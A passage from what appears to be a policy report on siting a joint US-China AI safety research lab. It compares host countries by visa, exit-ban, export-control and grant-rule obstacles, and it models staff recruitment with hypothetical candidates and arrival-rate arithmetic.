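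Canada has a separate rule for research grants. Since May 2024, federal agencies have refused grants in sensitive fields, including AI, if any researcher on the project has a current post at a listed institution or receives support from one. The original list had about 100 institutions, most of them Chinese and the rest Russian and Iranian. Unlike Proclamation 10043, the rule does not count past degrees. Li was no longer at Beihang, so he could have worked on a federal grant in Canada if the visa officer had let him in.

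A lab that paid its own staff would not need those grants, but its Canadian partners probably would. A Toronto professor with federal funding could not bring a Chinese colleague onto the project if that colleague also held a post at a listed university. The professor could publish with the Hangzhou researcher if the researcher had no such post.

Canada would be a particularly difficult host for senior people from Chinese companies. In December 2018, its police arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, in Vancouver on a US extradition request, and she could not go home until September 2021. Chinese officials already fear that Washington could detain an AI executive as a bargaining chip. Many other countries, including Britain, Germany and Switzerland, also have extradition arrangements with the United States, but Meng was arrested in Canada. A university researcher with no role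 in a company would have little to fear, although her sponsor in Beijing might not want to justify sending her to Vancouver.

### Mainland China and Hong Kong

A lab in Shanghai would solve most of the Hangzhou researcher's problems. She would not need a visa or approval to leave, and she would not have to guess how officials would receive her on her return. Specialists on the approval list could take part without any official risking blame for losing an engineer. China has also made entry easier for foreigners. Americans on their way to a third country can stay for up to ten days without a visa, and since October 2025 young science graduates have been able to apply for a K visa without a Chinese employer. A long post still requires a work permit.

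American staff would have to worry about being kept from leaving China. The new exit bans in Order No. 841 apply to Chinese citizens, but under the Exit and Entry Administration Law, officials can stop a foreigner who is a criminal suspect from leaving, and a court can stop one who is involved in an unsettled civil case. In July 2025 China barred Chenyue Mao, an American banker at Wells Fargo, from leaving and said she was involved in a criminal case. The same month, American newspapers reported that China had kept a US Commerce Department employee from leaving for months after he failed to mention his government job on his visa form. The American institute that tests AI models is part of that department.

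The US government warns that China can impose exit bans without a fair and transparent process. According to Outlook India, the people Washington considers at particular risk include American citizens of Chinese heritage, current and former government employees, and anyone travelling on a government-funded programme. These groups cover much of the lab's likely American staff. For example, they would include a professor who flew to Shanghai on a National Science Foundation grant and a Chinese-American colleague who went with her.

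The same article mentions Min Zin, a US citizen and expert on Myanmar whom Chinese authorities have detained on suspicion of endangering national security. The US government calls his detention wrongful. An AI researcher can avoid the political subjects that a Myanmar specialist deals with, but in 2023 China widened its Counterespionage Law to cover documents and data "related to national security and interests", which might include a file of weaknesses in a Chinese AI model. In 2025 a Chinese court sentenced a Japanese employee of the drug company Astellas to three and a half years in prison for espionage. Such cases are rare among foreigners who work in China, but a lab could not tell an American candidate exactly which conduct to avoid.

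Staff from Taiwan would have even less protection. Beijing regards them as Chinese citizens, and since the September rules took effect, Taipei has advised its people to be more careful about visiting the mainland. An international lab would probably employ some Taiwanese staff, and it could hardly hold meetings they were afraid to attend.

A Shanghai post could also hurt Americans' careers. Applicants for a security clearance must list foreign travel and close contacts with foreigners over the previous seven years, and investigators treat ties to China with particular suspicion. Two years there wouldn't automatically disqualify anyone, but it would probably mean a longer investigation, so someone who hopes to join a government testing institute later might decline the job. Grants are a more immediate problem. According to the University of Regina's newsletter, the Pentagon's funding restrictions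 cover the personnel and equipment of listed institutions. A lab that borrowed a computer cluster from Shanghai Jiao Tong University could therefore be off limits to every scientist with Pentagon funding.

A lab headquartered in Shanghai would find it hard to get American chips. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing requests to export Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), but it still presumes refusal for more powerful chips. The lab could not avoid these controls by putting its computers in another country, because bodies headquartered in China need a licence wherever they receive the chips, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. Its staff would also have trouble using American models, since OpenAI and Anthropic restrict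 access from China.

Hong Kong is more comfortable for foreigners than the mainland. Americans can visit for 90 days without a visa, and its universities teach in English. But American chip rules treat it as part of China, and its national security laws, passed in 2020 and 2024, expose foreign staff to some of the same legal uncertainty. Mainland scientists also need a travel permit to enter, and those on the approval list probably need clearance too. Hong Kong therefore lacks much of the mainland's advantage for Chinese staff and still carries the main risks for Americans. It would suit a short workshop on published research better than a permanent lab.

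### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates is the strongest Gulf candidate, mainly because it can get chips. Under November's rule, American officials review exports of advanced chips to the country with a presumption of approval, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Singaporean buyers get a case-by-case review. Americans and Chinese can both visit the Emirates without arranging a visa in advance, and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi recruits from both countries.

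The Emirates gained much of this access by moving away from China. G42, the country's largest AI company, said in 2023 that it would phase out Chinese hardware to keep its American partners, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it the following year. An Emirati lab that gave Chinese scientists a prominent role could make Washington reconsider that access. The worldwide limit on Chinese companies' access to computing power also applies there.

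Researchers would also want to know how the authorities treat academics. In 2018 the Emirates arrested Matthew Hedges, a British doctoral student who was studying the country's security policy, and a court sentenced him to life in prison for spying. The president pardoned him within days. The government considered his subject sensitive, so his case is weak evidence of how it would treat interpretability researchers, but a lab whose staff publish on the dangers of AI would need a firm promise of academic freedom. There is little public evidence on how Chinese and American AI researchers have fared when working together in the Emirates.

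The Emirates would be one of the easier hosts for Russians, who can visit for 90 days without a visa. The lab's banks would still have to comply with American sanctions, and a Russian company's use of advanced chips would count towards the same limit as a Chinese company's.

### Paired sites with short visits

The lab could instead have two sites. Suppose Tsinghua hosts one team and the Geneva lab another, and both are developing a monitor that reports how much computing power a data centre uses to train a model. Each team installs the monitor on its own machines. Once a month, one team tries to train a larger model than it has declared, and the other tries to detect this from the readings. They swap roles each time. The two clusters would probably use different chips, which helps because a real agreement would have to cover both American and Chinese hardware.

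The Hangzhou researcher could work on the Chinese side without getting a foreign visa or being away for two years, and the Americans on the Geneva team would not have to live in China. The two teams would still need to meet, and Singapore would be convenient because members from both countries can visit without a visa. The Joint Verification Experiment worked through visits of a few weeks. Similar visits would suit a monitoring project, since each side mostly wants to inspect the other's equipment and ask questions about it.

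People on China's approval list need permission to leave for every trip, including short visits. If six Chinese team members met the others every six months, they would need 24 approvals over two years, compared with six if each took a two-year post and never went home. A refusal would matter less than it would for a two-year post, because the others could go ahead with the meeting without that person. The lab should ask the Chinese sponsor for one approval that covers all four meetings.

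Getting permission to work is harder in some ways when colleagues are in different countries, because every file they send crosses a border and both governments can treat it as an export. At a single site, they can discuss a problem at a whiteboard, although the deemed-export rule may restrict what an American tells a Chinese colleague. According to the Hindustan Times article on founders, China passed laws this year that ban the export of some AI technologies, including frontier models and source code. Most of this difficulty goes away if the teams put all their code in a public repository from the first day.

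The Americans in Geneva would also have a Chinese institution as a formal partner, which is a bigger problem for Pentagon grant holders than one colleague on leave from a company. Tsinghua is not among the universities the Pentagon added to its list in July, but the list changes every year. The agreement between the sites should let either site replace its partner institution without ending the project.

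People who work apart learn less from each other. Li, of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, expects elite researchers to keep crossing borders while younger ones become less mobile. "What stops moving is the tacit layer", Li says in ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026). A security officer at a frontier lab might welcome the loss of this unwritten know-how, but in verification the loss would make partners slower to trust each other's instruments.

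### Remote work on open-weight models

The Hangzhou researcher could also stay at home, download an open-weight model, and share her experiments with the Geneva lab online. She would not need a visa or approval to travel, so the lab could start next month, and no officer could stop her at the border on the way back.

Open-weight models are good enough for much of the work. Bengio and colleagues estimate that they are three to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the skill. Research on detecting deception in a six-month-old model will usually still apply to newer ones. The priorities Bengio and colleagues list include making open-weight models forget dangerous knowledge in a way that users cannot easily reverse. Scientists in different countries could study this together. Another priority is retraining a model for harm to see what it could do. A lab should not run that experiment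 over a shared connection, because it produces a dangerous model that can be copied.

The remaining permission is for the work itself. If the Geneva lab gave the Hangzhou researcher an account on eight H100s, it would probably be supplying computing power to a Chinese company, because she would still work for one. Eight chips are only about 1 per cent of the limit. The lab would have to be careful if it rented the chips from a cloud company with large Chinese customers, since officials may add those customers' use together. She could avoid the question by using her own company's machines.

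China's rules, including Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law, would still apply to her. Her employer would have to check that she did not share controlled code. Officials could question her about her foreign colleagues without waiting for her to return from abroad. Written messages make this easier, so the lab should assume that officials may read every exchange, and it should discuss only material it intends to publish.

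Remote work suits interpretability and the writing of test methods. It doesn't suit projects in which the two sides need to trust each other's equipment, or hardware work, because a scientist working remotely can't open a chip's casing. She also gets no European salary, residence permit or lawyer if something goes wrong at home.

### The sites compared

Switzerland is the best single site for two-year posts if a treaty creates the lab. Americans and Chinese would enter on the same terms, and the lab's location would not require it to get a licence to buy chips. Singapore is better for regular short meetings and for Chinese scientists who already live in Asia outside the mainland. Its prospects for a permanent lab depend on how readily Washington grants chip licences there, which won't be clear for some months.

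| Site | Leaving home | Entering | Working on the subject | Returning home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Listed Chinese staff need approval, and Beijing is wary of relocation there | Easy for both | No general clearance, but the lab's own chips need an American licence | Uncertain for Chinese; low risk for Americans who follow grant rules |
| Switzerland | Listed Chinese staff need approval | Similar permits for both; simplest under a treaty | University checks affect Chinese most; chips come from abroad | Uncertain for Chinese; low risk for Americans who follow grant rules |
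| Germany | Listed Chinese staff need approval | Same permit, but Chinese need a visa first | Universities set their own checks | Uncertain for Chinese; low legal risk for Americans |
| Canada | Listed Chinese staff need approval; executives may fear extradition | Easy for Americans; security review for Chinese | Federal grants exclude people with current posts at listed institutions | Uncertain for Chinese; low risk for Americans |
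| Mainland China | Not needed for Chinese | Work permit for Americans | Advanced American chips and models are hard to obtain | Exit bans and career damage possible for Americans |
| Hong Kong | Mainland staff need a travel permit | Easy visits; work visa for Americans | American chip rules treat it as China | Some of the mainland's risks for Americans |
| United Arab Emirates | Listed Chinese staff need approval | Easy for both | Good supply of chips, which may depend on distance from China | Little evidence for either |
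| United States | Beijing discourages travel by leading AI staff | Some Chinese cannot get J or F visas | Some projects need an export licence | Chinese may lose re-entry after a visit home; no journey for Americans |
| Britain | Listed Chinese staff need approval | Work visa for both | Chinese need ATAS at most universities; Americans do not | Uncertain for Chinese; low risk for Americans |
| Paired sites, meetings in Singapore | Listed Chinese staff need approval for each trip | Short visits without a visa for both | Export rules apply to whatever the teams send each other | Short absences; grant rules still apply to Americans |
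| Remote work on open models | Not needed | Not needed | Export rules and the limit on computing power apply | No journey, but Chinese officials can still question staff |

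## A worked example: six candidates, four sites and one hiring plan

Suppose the lab's founders have money for a first group of staff but have not yet chosen between the United States, Britain, Singapore and Switzerland. In the United States and Britain the lab would belong to a university. In Singapore it would share the government's research campus, and in Geneva it would have treaty status. Six imaginary people have applied for two-year posts in the open tier:

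- A senior researcher at DeepSeek who helped train its latest models.
- A Tsinghua professor who directs an AI institute.
- A postdoctoral researcher at a civilian institute in Beijing, with a doctorate from Beihang.
- A Chinese citizen with a British doctorate who works for an AI company in London.
- A professor in California, born in Wuhan and now an American citizen, with a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF).
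- An Iranian citizen who took her doctorate in Germany and still lives there.

The table gives the first of the four permissions likely to fail or stall for each of them.

| Candidate | United States | Britain | Singapore | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek researcher | Leaving | Leaving | Leaving | Leaving |
| Tsinghua professor | Leaving | Leaving | Leaving | Leaving |
| Beihang postdoc | Entering (no J visa) | Working (ATAS) | Returning | Returning |
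| Chinese citizen in London | Entering (security review) | Working (ATAS) | Returning | Returning |
| American professor | Working (grant rules) | Working (grant rules) | Working (grant rules) | Working (grant rules) |
| Iranian graduate | Entering (citizenship ban) | Working (ATAS) | Working (sanctions checks) | Working (sanctions checks) |

For half of the candidates, the first obstacle is the same at every site, so the founders cannot remove it by choosing a different country.

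### The DeepSeek researcher and the Tsinghua professor

DeepSeek holds its staff's passports, and someone who helped train its latest models is an obvious person for officials to put on the approval list. Only a sponsor above the company, probably the industry ministry, could get him out for two years. Geneva is his best chance, because Beijing discourages trips to the United States and, after the Manus affair, may doubt that he would come back from Singapore.

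Even with Beijing's approval, he would be an awkward colleague for Americans. By June 2026 a US government panel had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reports that Washington banned DeepSeek from federal agencies in October, partly because its servers are in China. The ban covers the company's products, not its employees, but an American official would now find it harder to justify a national-interest exemption for one of them.

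The founders should not offer him a post in the first group. They could ask DeepSeek to let him work from Hangzhou, studying its open-weight models on the company's machines and sharing the results online.

The Tsinghua professor has better prospects because Beijing has restricted prominent academics for years, so his university should know whom to ask. His family may need permission too, since Bloomberg reported in September that the older restrictions on leading university researchers also affect their families. Even with permission, he could hardly run an institute in Beijing from Geneva for two years.

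The lab could instead offer him four three-week visits, all covered by one approval. Singapore would suit these visits because he would not need a visa. He could apply for a B-1 visa for meetings in the United States. At a British university, he would need an ATAS certificate before starting any research, even as a visitor.

A British host would also look closely at his institute's funding. ABC News' *UK tells academics to cut ties with Chinese institute* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the government told universities to stop working with the China General Technology Research Institute. MI5 had warned that the institute funds research that helps Chinese state security to spy. According to Mondaq's *MI5 Warning*, more than 100 academics linked to British institutions had contributed to its projects, including some on AI, without knowing this. The professor might not know where a co-author's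 money came from either, so the lab should ask about funding before it invites him.

### The Beihang postdoc and the Iranian graduate

The postdoc is probably not important enough to be on China's approval list, so the table assumes that his institute releases him. If he is on the list, he will stall at the same point as the professor.

In the United States, Proclamation 10043 would almost certainly bar him from a J visa because of where he studied. The university could pay for an H-1B or ask for a national-interest exemption, but few people at his stage would qualify for an O-1. In Britain, ATAS officials would see Beihang on his form, and he is presumably more likely to be refused than the average researcher. He could avoid needing an ATAS certificate by getting a Global Talent visa, or the founders could set up the lab outside a university.

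In Singapore or Geneva, the lab's own vetting might be the only check on his past. The lab should read his papers, ask who paid for his doctorate and find out whether he still works with his old supervisor. If the answers are satisfactory, he can join a project on open-weight models, but not the team that runs the computing cluster. The lab could then tell an American partner exactly what it had checked.

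The Iranian graduate's German doctorate does not help her get an American visa, because the ban depends on citizenship. She would need a national-interest exception or a German passport. The passport would also exempt her from ATAS and so solve her problem at two sites, but she can't get one in time for the first group.

Singapore and Switzerland have no ban that would stop her, but the lab's bank may hesitate to pay an Iranian citizen, and an American cloud company may refuse her an account. The founders should settle both points before she gives up her job. It may be simplest to pay a German institute to employ her and let her visit Geneva.

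### The London researcher and the American professor

The Chinese citizen in London has already left China. Her employer has no student sponsor licence, so her current job does not require ATAS clearance. If she moves to a British university to do less sensitive work, she will need a new ATAS certificate, even if she had one for her doctorate. She should keep her job until the certificate arrives, or apply for a Global Talent visa. She can apply for an American post from London. If she has no tie that Proclamation 10043 covers, the main risk is a long security review.

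In Singapore or Geneva, her difficulties would begin when she wanted to visit her parents in China. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said of Chinese AI specialists who had gone home that "these might be one way journeys", according to Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. His remark was a quip, and the reported curbs apply only to selected people. But two years at the lab could make her one of them, and only the Chinese government can promise that she will be able to leave.

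The American professor can work at any of the four sites, but his grant rules apply at all of them. In July 2026 the NSF announced that its money could no longer pay for collaborations with entities on American restricted-party lists. *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that the ban also covers those entities' employees and replaces a policy of weighing each case. The agency intends to apply it in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October (Hsiao, 2026, *US-funded researchers barred from working with blacklisted Chinese entities from 2027*).

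Hiring one candidate can therefore cause the lab to lose another. The professor could work with the Beihang postdoc, who left Beihang years ago, as long as the postdoc's current institute is not listed. But he could not use NSF money to work with a serving Beihang professor. If the Commerce Department adds DeepSeek to the Entity List, he would also have to stop any NSF-funded work with the DeepSeek researcher, even if they only shared results online. The lab should put him and the DeepSeek researcher on separate projects from the start, and ask the NSF in writing how it treats someone on leave from a listed institution.

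### How many people would arrive

The founders need a rough idea of how many offers to make:

arrivals = offers × acceptance × exit approval × host clearance

Acceptance is the share of people offered a job who say yes. Exit approval is the share of those people whom China lets leave, and host clearance is the share of those allowed to leave who pass the host country's visa and security checks. With 20 offers in China, acceptance of 0.6, exit approval of 0.5 and host clearance of 0.9, the lab gets 5.4 arrivals. If exit approval is 0.1, the lab gets 1.1.

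These rates are assumptions. The clearance rate of 0.9 is based loosely on ATAS, under which British officials refused 7.3 per cent of researchers in 2025, and leaves some room for people who give up waiting. The acceptance rates of 0.5 and 0.1 are guesses for an optimistic and a pessimistic case, because the press reports on China's approval list give no refusal rate.

The next table changes one rate at a time and keeps the others at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9.

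| Rate | Low value | Arrivals | High value | Arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 0.3 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| Exit approval | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 8.6 |
| Host clearance | 0.7 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 6.0 |

Because the formula multiplies the rates, doubling any of them doubles the arrivals. Exit approval matters most because it is the least certain. Raising host clearance to 100% would add less than one arrival. A founder with a free month should therefore use it to find a Chinese sponsor before lobbying for faster visas.

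The average also doesn't show which kinds of researchers would come. Suppose ten offers go to postdocs with an exit approval rate of 0.8, and ten to company researchers with a rate of 0.1. The lab could expect 4.3 postdocs and 0.5 company researchers. It would have almost nobody who has built a leading model, even though the total of 4.9 looks healthy.

If the lab made more offers to compensate for a low approval rate, it would harm many of the people who accepted. At an approval rate of 0.1, it would need about 93 offers to get five arrivals. About 56 people would accept, and about 50 of them would be refused permission to leave China. Those 50, about ten for every scientist hired, would each have told an employer, and perhaps a ministry, that they wanted to work with Americans.

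The formula also gives only an average. If officials decide each case separately and the rate is 0.1, there is about a one in three chance that none of the 20 arrives. If a single official decides for the whole group and is as likely to say yes as no, the lab gets either about 11 people or none, though the average is still 5.4. The founders should have enough money for the larger group and enough other staff to start if nobody arrives.

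### Offers to Chinese scientists abroad

People like the London researcher need no approval to leave, so 20 offers to them would bring 20 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 10.8 arrivals, twice the hopeful figure for offers inside China. Some will refuse because they fear they could no longer travel home safely, but acceptance would have to fall from 0.6 to 0.3 before the two groups produced the same number of arrivals.

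The formula only covers the period until they arrive, though, and their main risk comes later. If all 10.8 visited China once during the two years and one visitor in ten could not leave, the lab would lose about one of them. That would leave the lab with a vacancy, but it could separate the scientist from a partner and a home in Europe. The one-in-ten rate is another assumption, and nobody has the data to improve on it.

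Staff who come directly from China can face the same problem. If the 5.4 arrivals each flew home once and needed new approval, granted at the same rate of 0.5, only 2.7 would return to the lab. One approval covering the whole posting would prevent this, and would keep as many staff at the lab as doubling the number of offers.

Recruiting outside China brings more people, but recruits from inside China have the ties to Chinese institutes that lead both governments to trust the lab's results. A sensible first round would make ten offers inside China and ten outside. At the assumed rates, this gives 8.1 arrivals if the exit approval rate is 0.5 and 5.9 if it is 0.1, enough for the lab to open in either case.

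### The founders' order of work

**Agenda.** The founders should start with two projects, one on verification and one on interpretability in open-weight models, and write the one-page risk assessment for each. They should promise to publish the results and refuse any partner who wants a veto over publication. Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities* reports that American controls on dual-use technology do not cover the results of research meant for publication, provided that the researchers accept no secrecy restrictions. It warns that Washington may narrow this protection, but a project could already lose it by giving a company a veto.

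**Government assurances.** Once they have the project list, the founders can propose ten named posts to Beijing and the American research agencies and ask each for written assurances. They cannot wait for the agenda before requesting an exemption from the American chip rule, because comments close on 19 January 2027.

**Site.** The answers should decide the site:

- If Beijing agrees to two-year posts and Switzerland offers a treaty, the lab should go to Geneva.
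- If Beijing agrees only to short visits, paired sites with meetings in Singapore make more sense.
- If Beijing doesn't answer at all, the lab can still open in Geneva with Chinese staff recruited abroad and a remote project with colleagues in China.

A founder who signs a lease first will be tempted to read every answer as support for that city.

**First cohort.** The people recruited abroad should start first, so that the projects are running when the others arrive. In China, the lab should begin with three requests, for one person each from a university, a state-backed institute and a company. It can send the rest if at least one succeeds, and if all three fail, it will have exposed three people instead of six.

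**Review dates.** Even a few requests are informative once the four-month deadline has passed. Ten offers in China would lead to about six requests. If the true approval rate were 0.5 and officials decided each case separately, all six would fail about one time in 64. At a rate of 0.1, all six would fail about half the time. Six refusals would therefore be good evidence that the true rate is closer to 0.1, and the lab should then switch to short visits or remote work. The evidence would be much weaker if one official had decided all six cases.

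The founders should also plan now to review the chip rule after mid-February 2027, when the grace period for existing data centres ends, and to check the Pentagon's list in July, the month it last grew.

### Signs that a channel is closing

The lab should watch for events that change what its own staff can do, rather than rely on a single alarming headline. After MI5's alert about the China General Technology Research Institute, an MP asked whether ATAS would change. A minister replied on 26 October that the government had no current plans to reform it in connection with the alert (UK Parliament, *China General Technology Research Institute*, 2026). Universities had to drop one funder, but Chinese applicants faced the same rules as before.

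| Sign | What the lab should do |
|---|---|
| Requests stall at several Chinese employers in the same month | Send no new requests until the sponsor explains |
| Junior researchers or their relatives start to need approval for trips | Get family approval in writing before making more offers |
| Chinese officials advise against travel to the host country | Hold the next meeting somewhere else |
| Washington lists DeepSeek, Tsinghua or another partner | Move American grant holders to other projects the same week |
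| A member of staff visits China and cannot leave | Keep paying her, and warn colleagues before they book flights |

Advice against travel may come before any formal ban. According to *China: New Border Decree Curtails Right to Leave* (Human Rights Watch, 2026), Order No. 841 lets immigration officers "dissuade" citizens from going to "high-risk" countries without defining either the risk or when officers may step in. The provision's travel warnings are mainly about wars, crime and epidemics, so they should not affect travel to Switzerland. If an officer used the provision to talk a scientist out of flying to Geneva, the lab would probably hear about it only from her, so she needs to know in advance whom to call.
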